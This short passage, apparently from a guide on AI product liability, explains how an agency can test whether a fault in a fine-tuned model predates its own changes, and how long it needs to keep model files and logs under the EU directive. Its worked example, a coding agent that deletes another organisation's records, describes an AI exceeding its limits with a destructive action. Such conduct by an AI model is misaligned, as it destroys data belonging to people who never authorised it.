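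It is hard to tell which parts of a modified model are unchanged, because full fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly. A fault may come from the original training, the new data or both together. The best available test is to give the original and modified models the same prompt many times. If the coding agent deleted another organisation's records after fine-tuning, and the original model does the same at a similar rate, the fault probably predates the agency's changes. If only the fine-tuned model does it, the agency will struggle to blame the developer. LoRA makes this comparison easier because staff can detach the added weights and leave the original model unchanged.

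The agency can run that test only if it has kept the original file, the training log and a record of the instructions and permissions in force at the time. It should keep them for as long as somebody could bring a claim. Under the EU directive, that is normally ten years after the product goes on sale, and up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.
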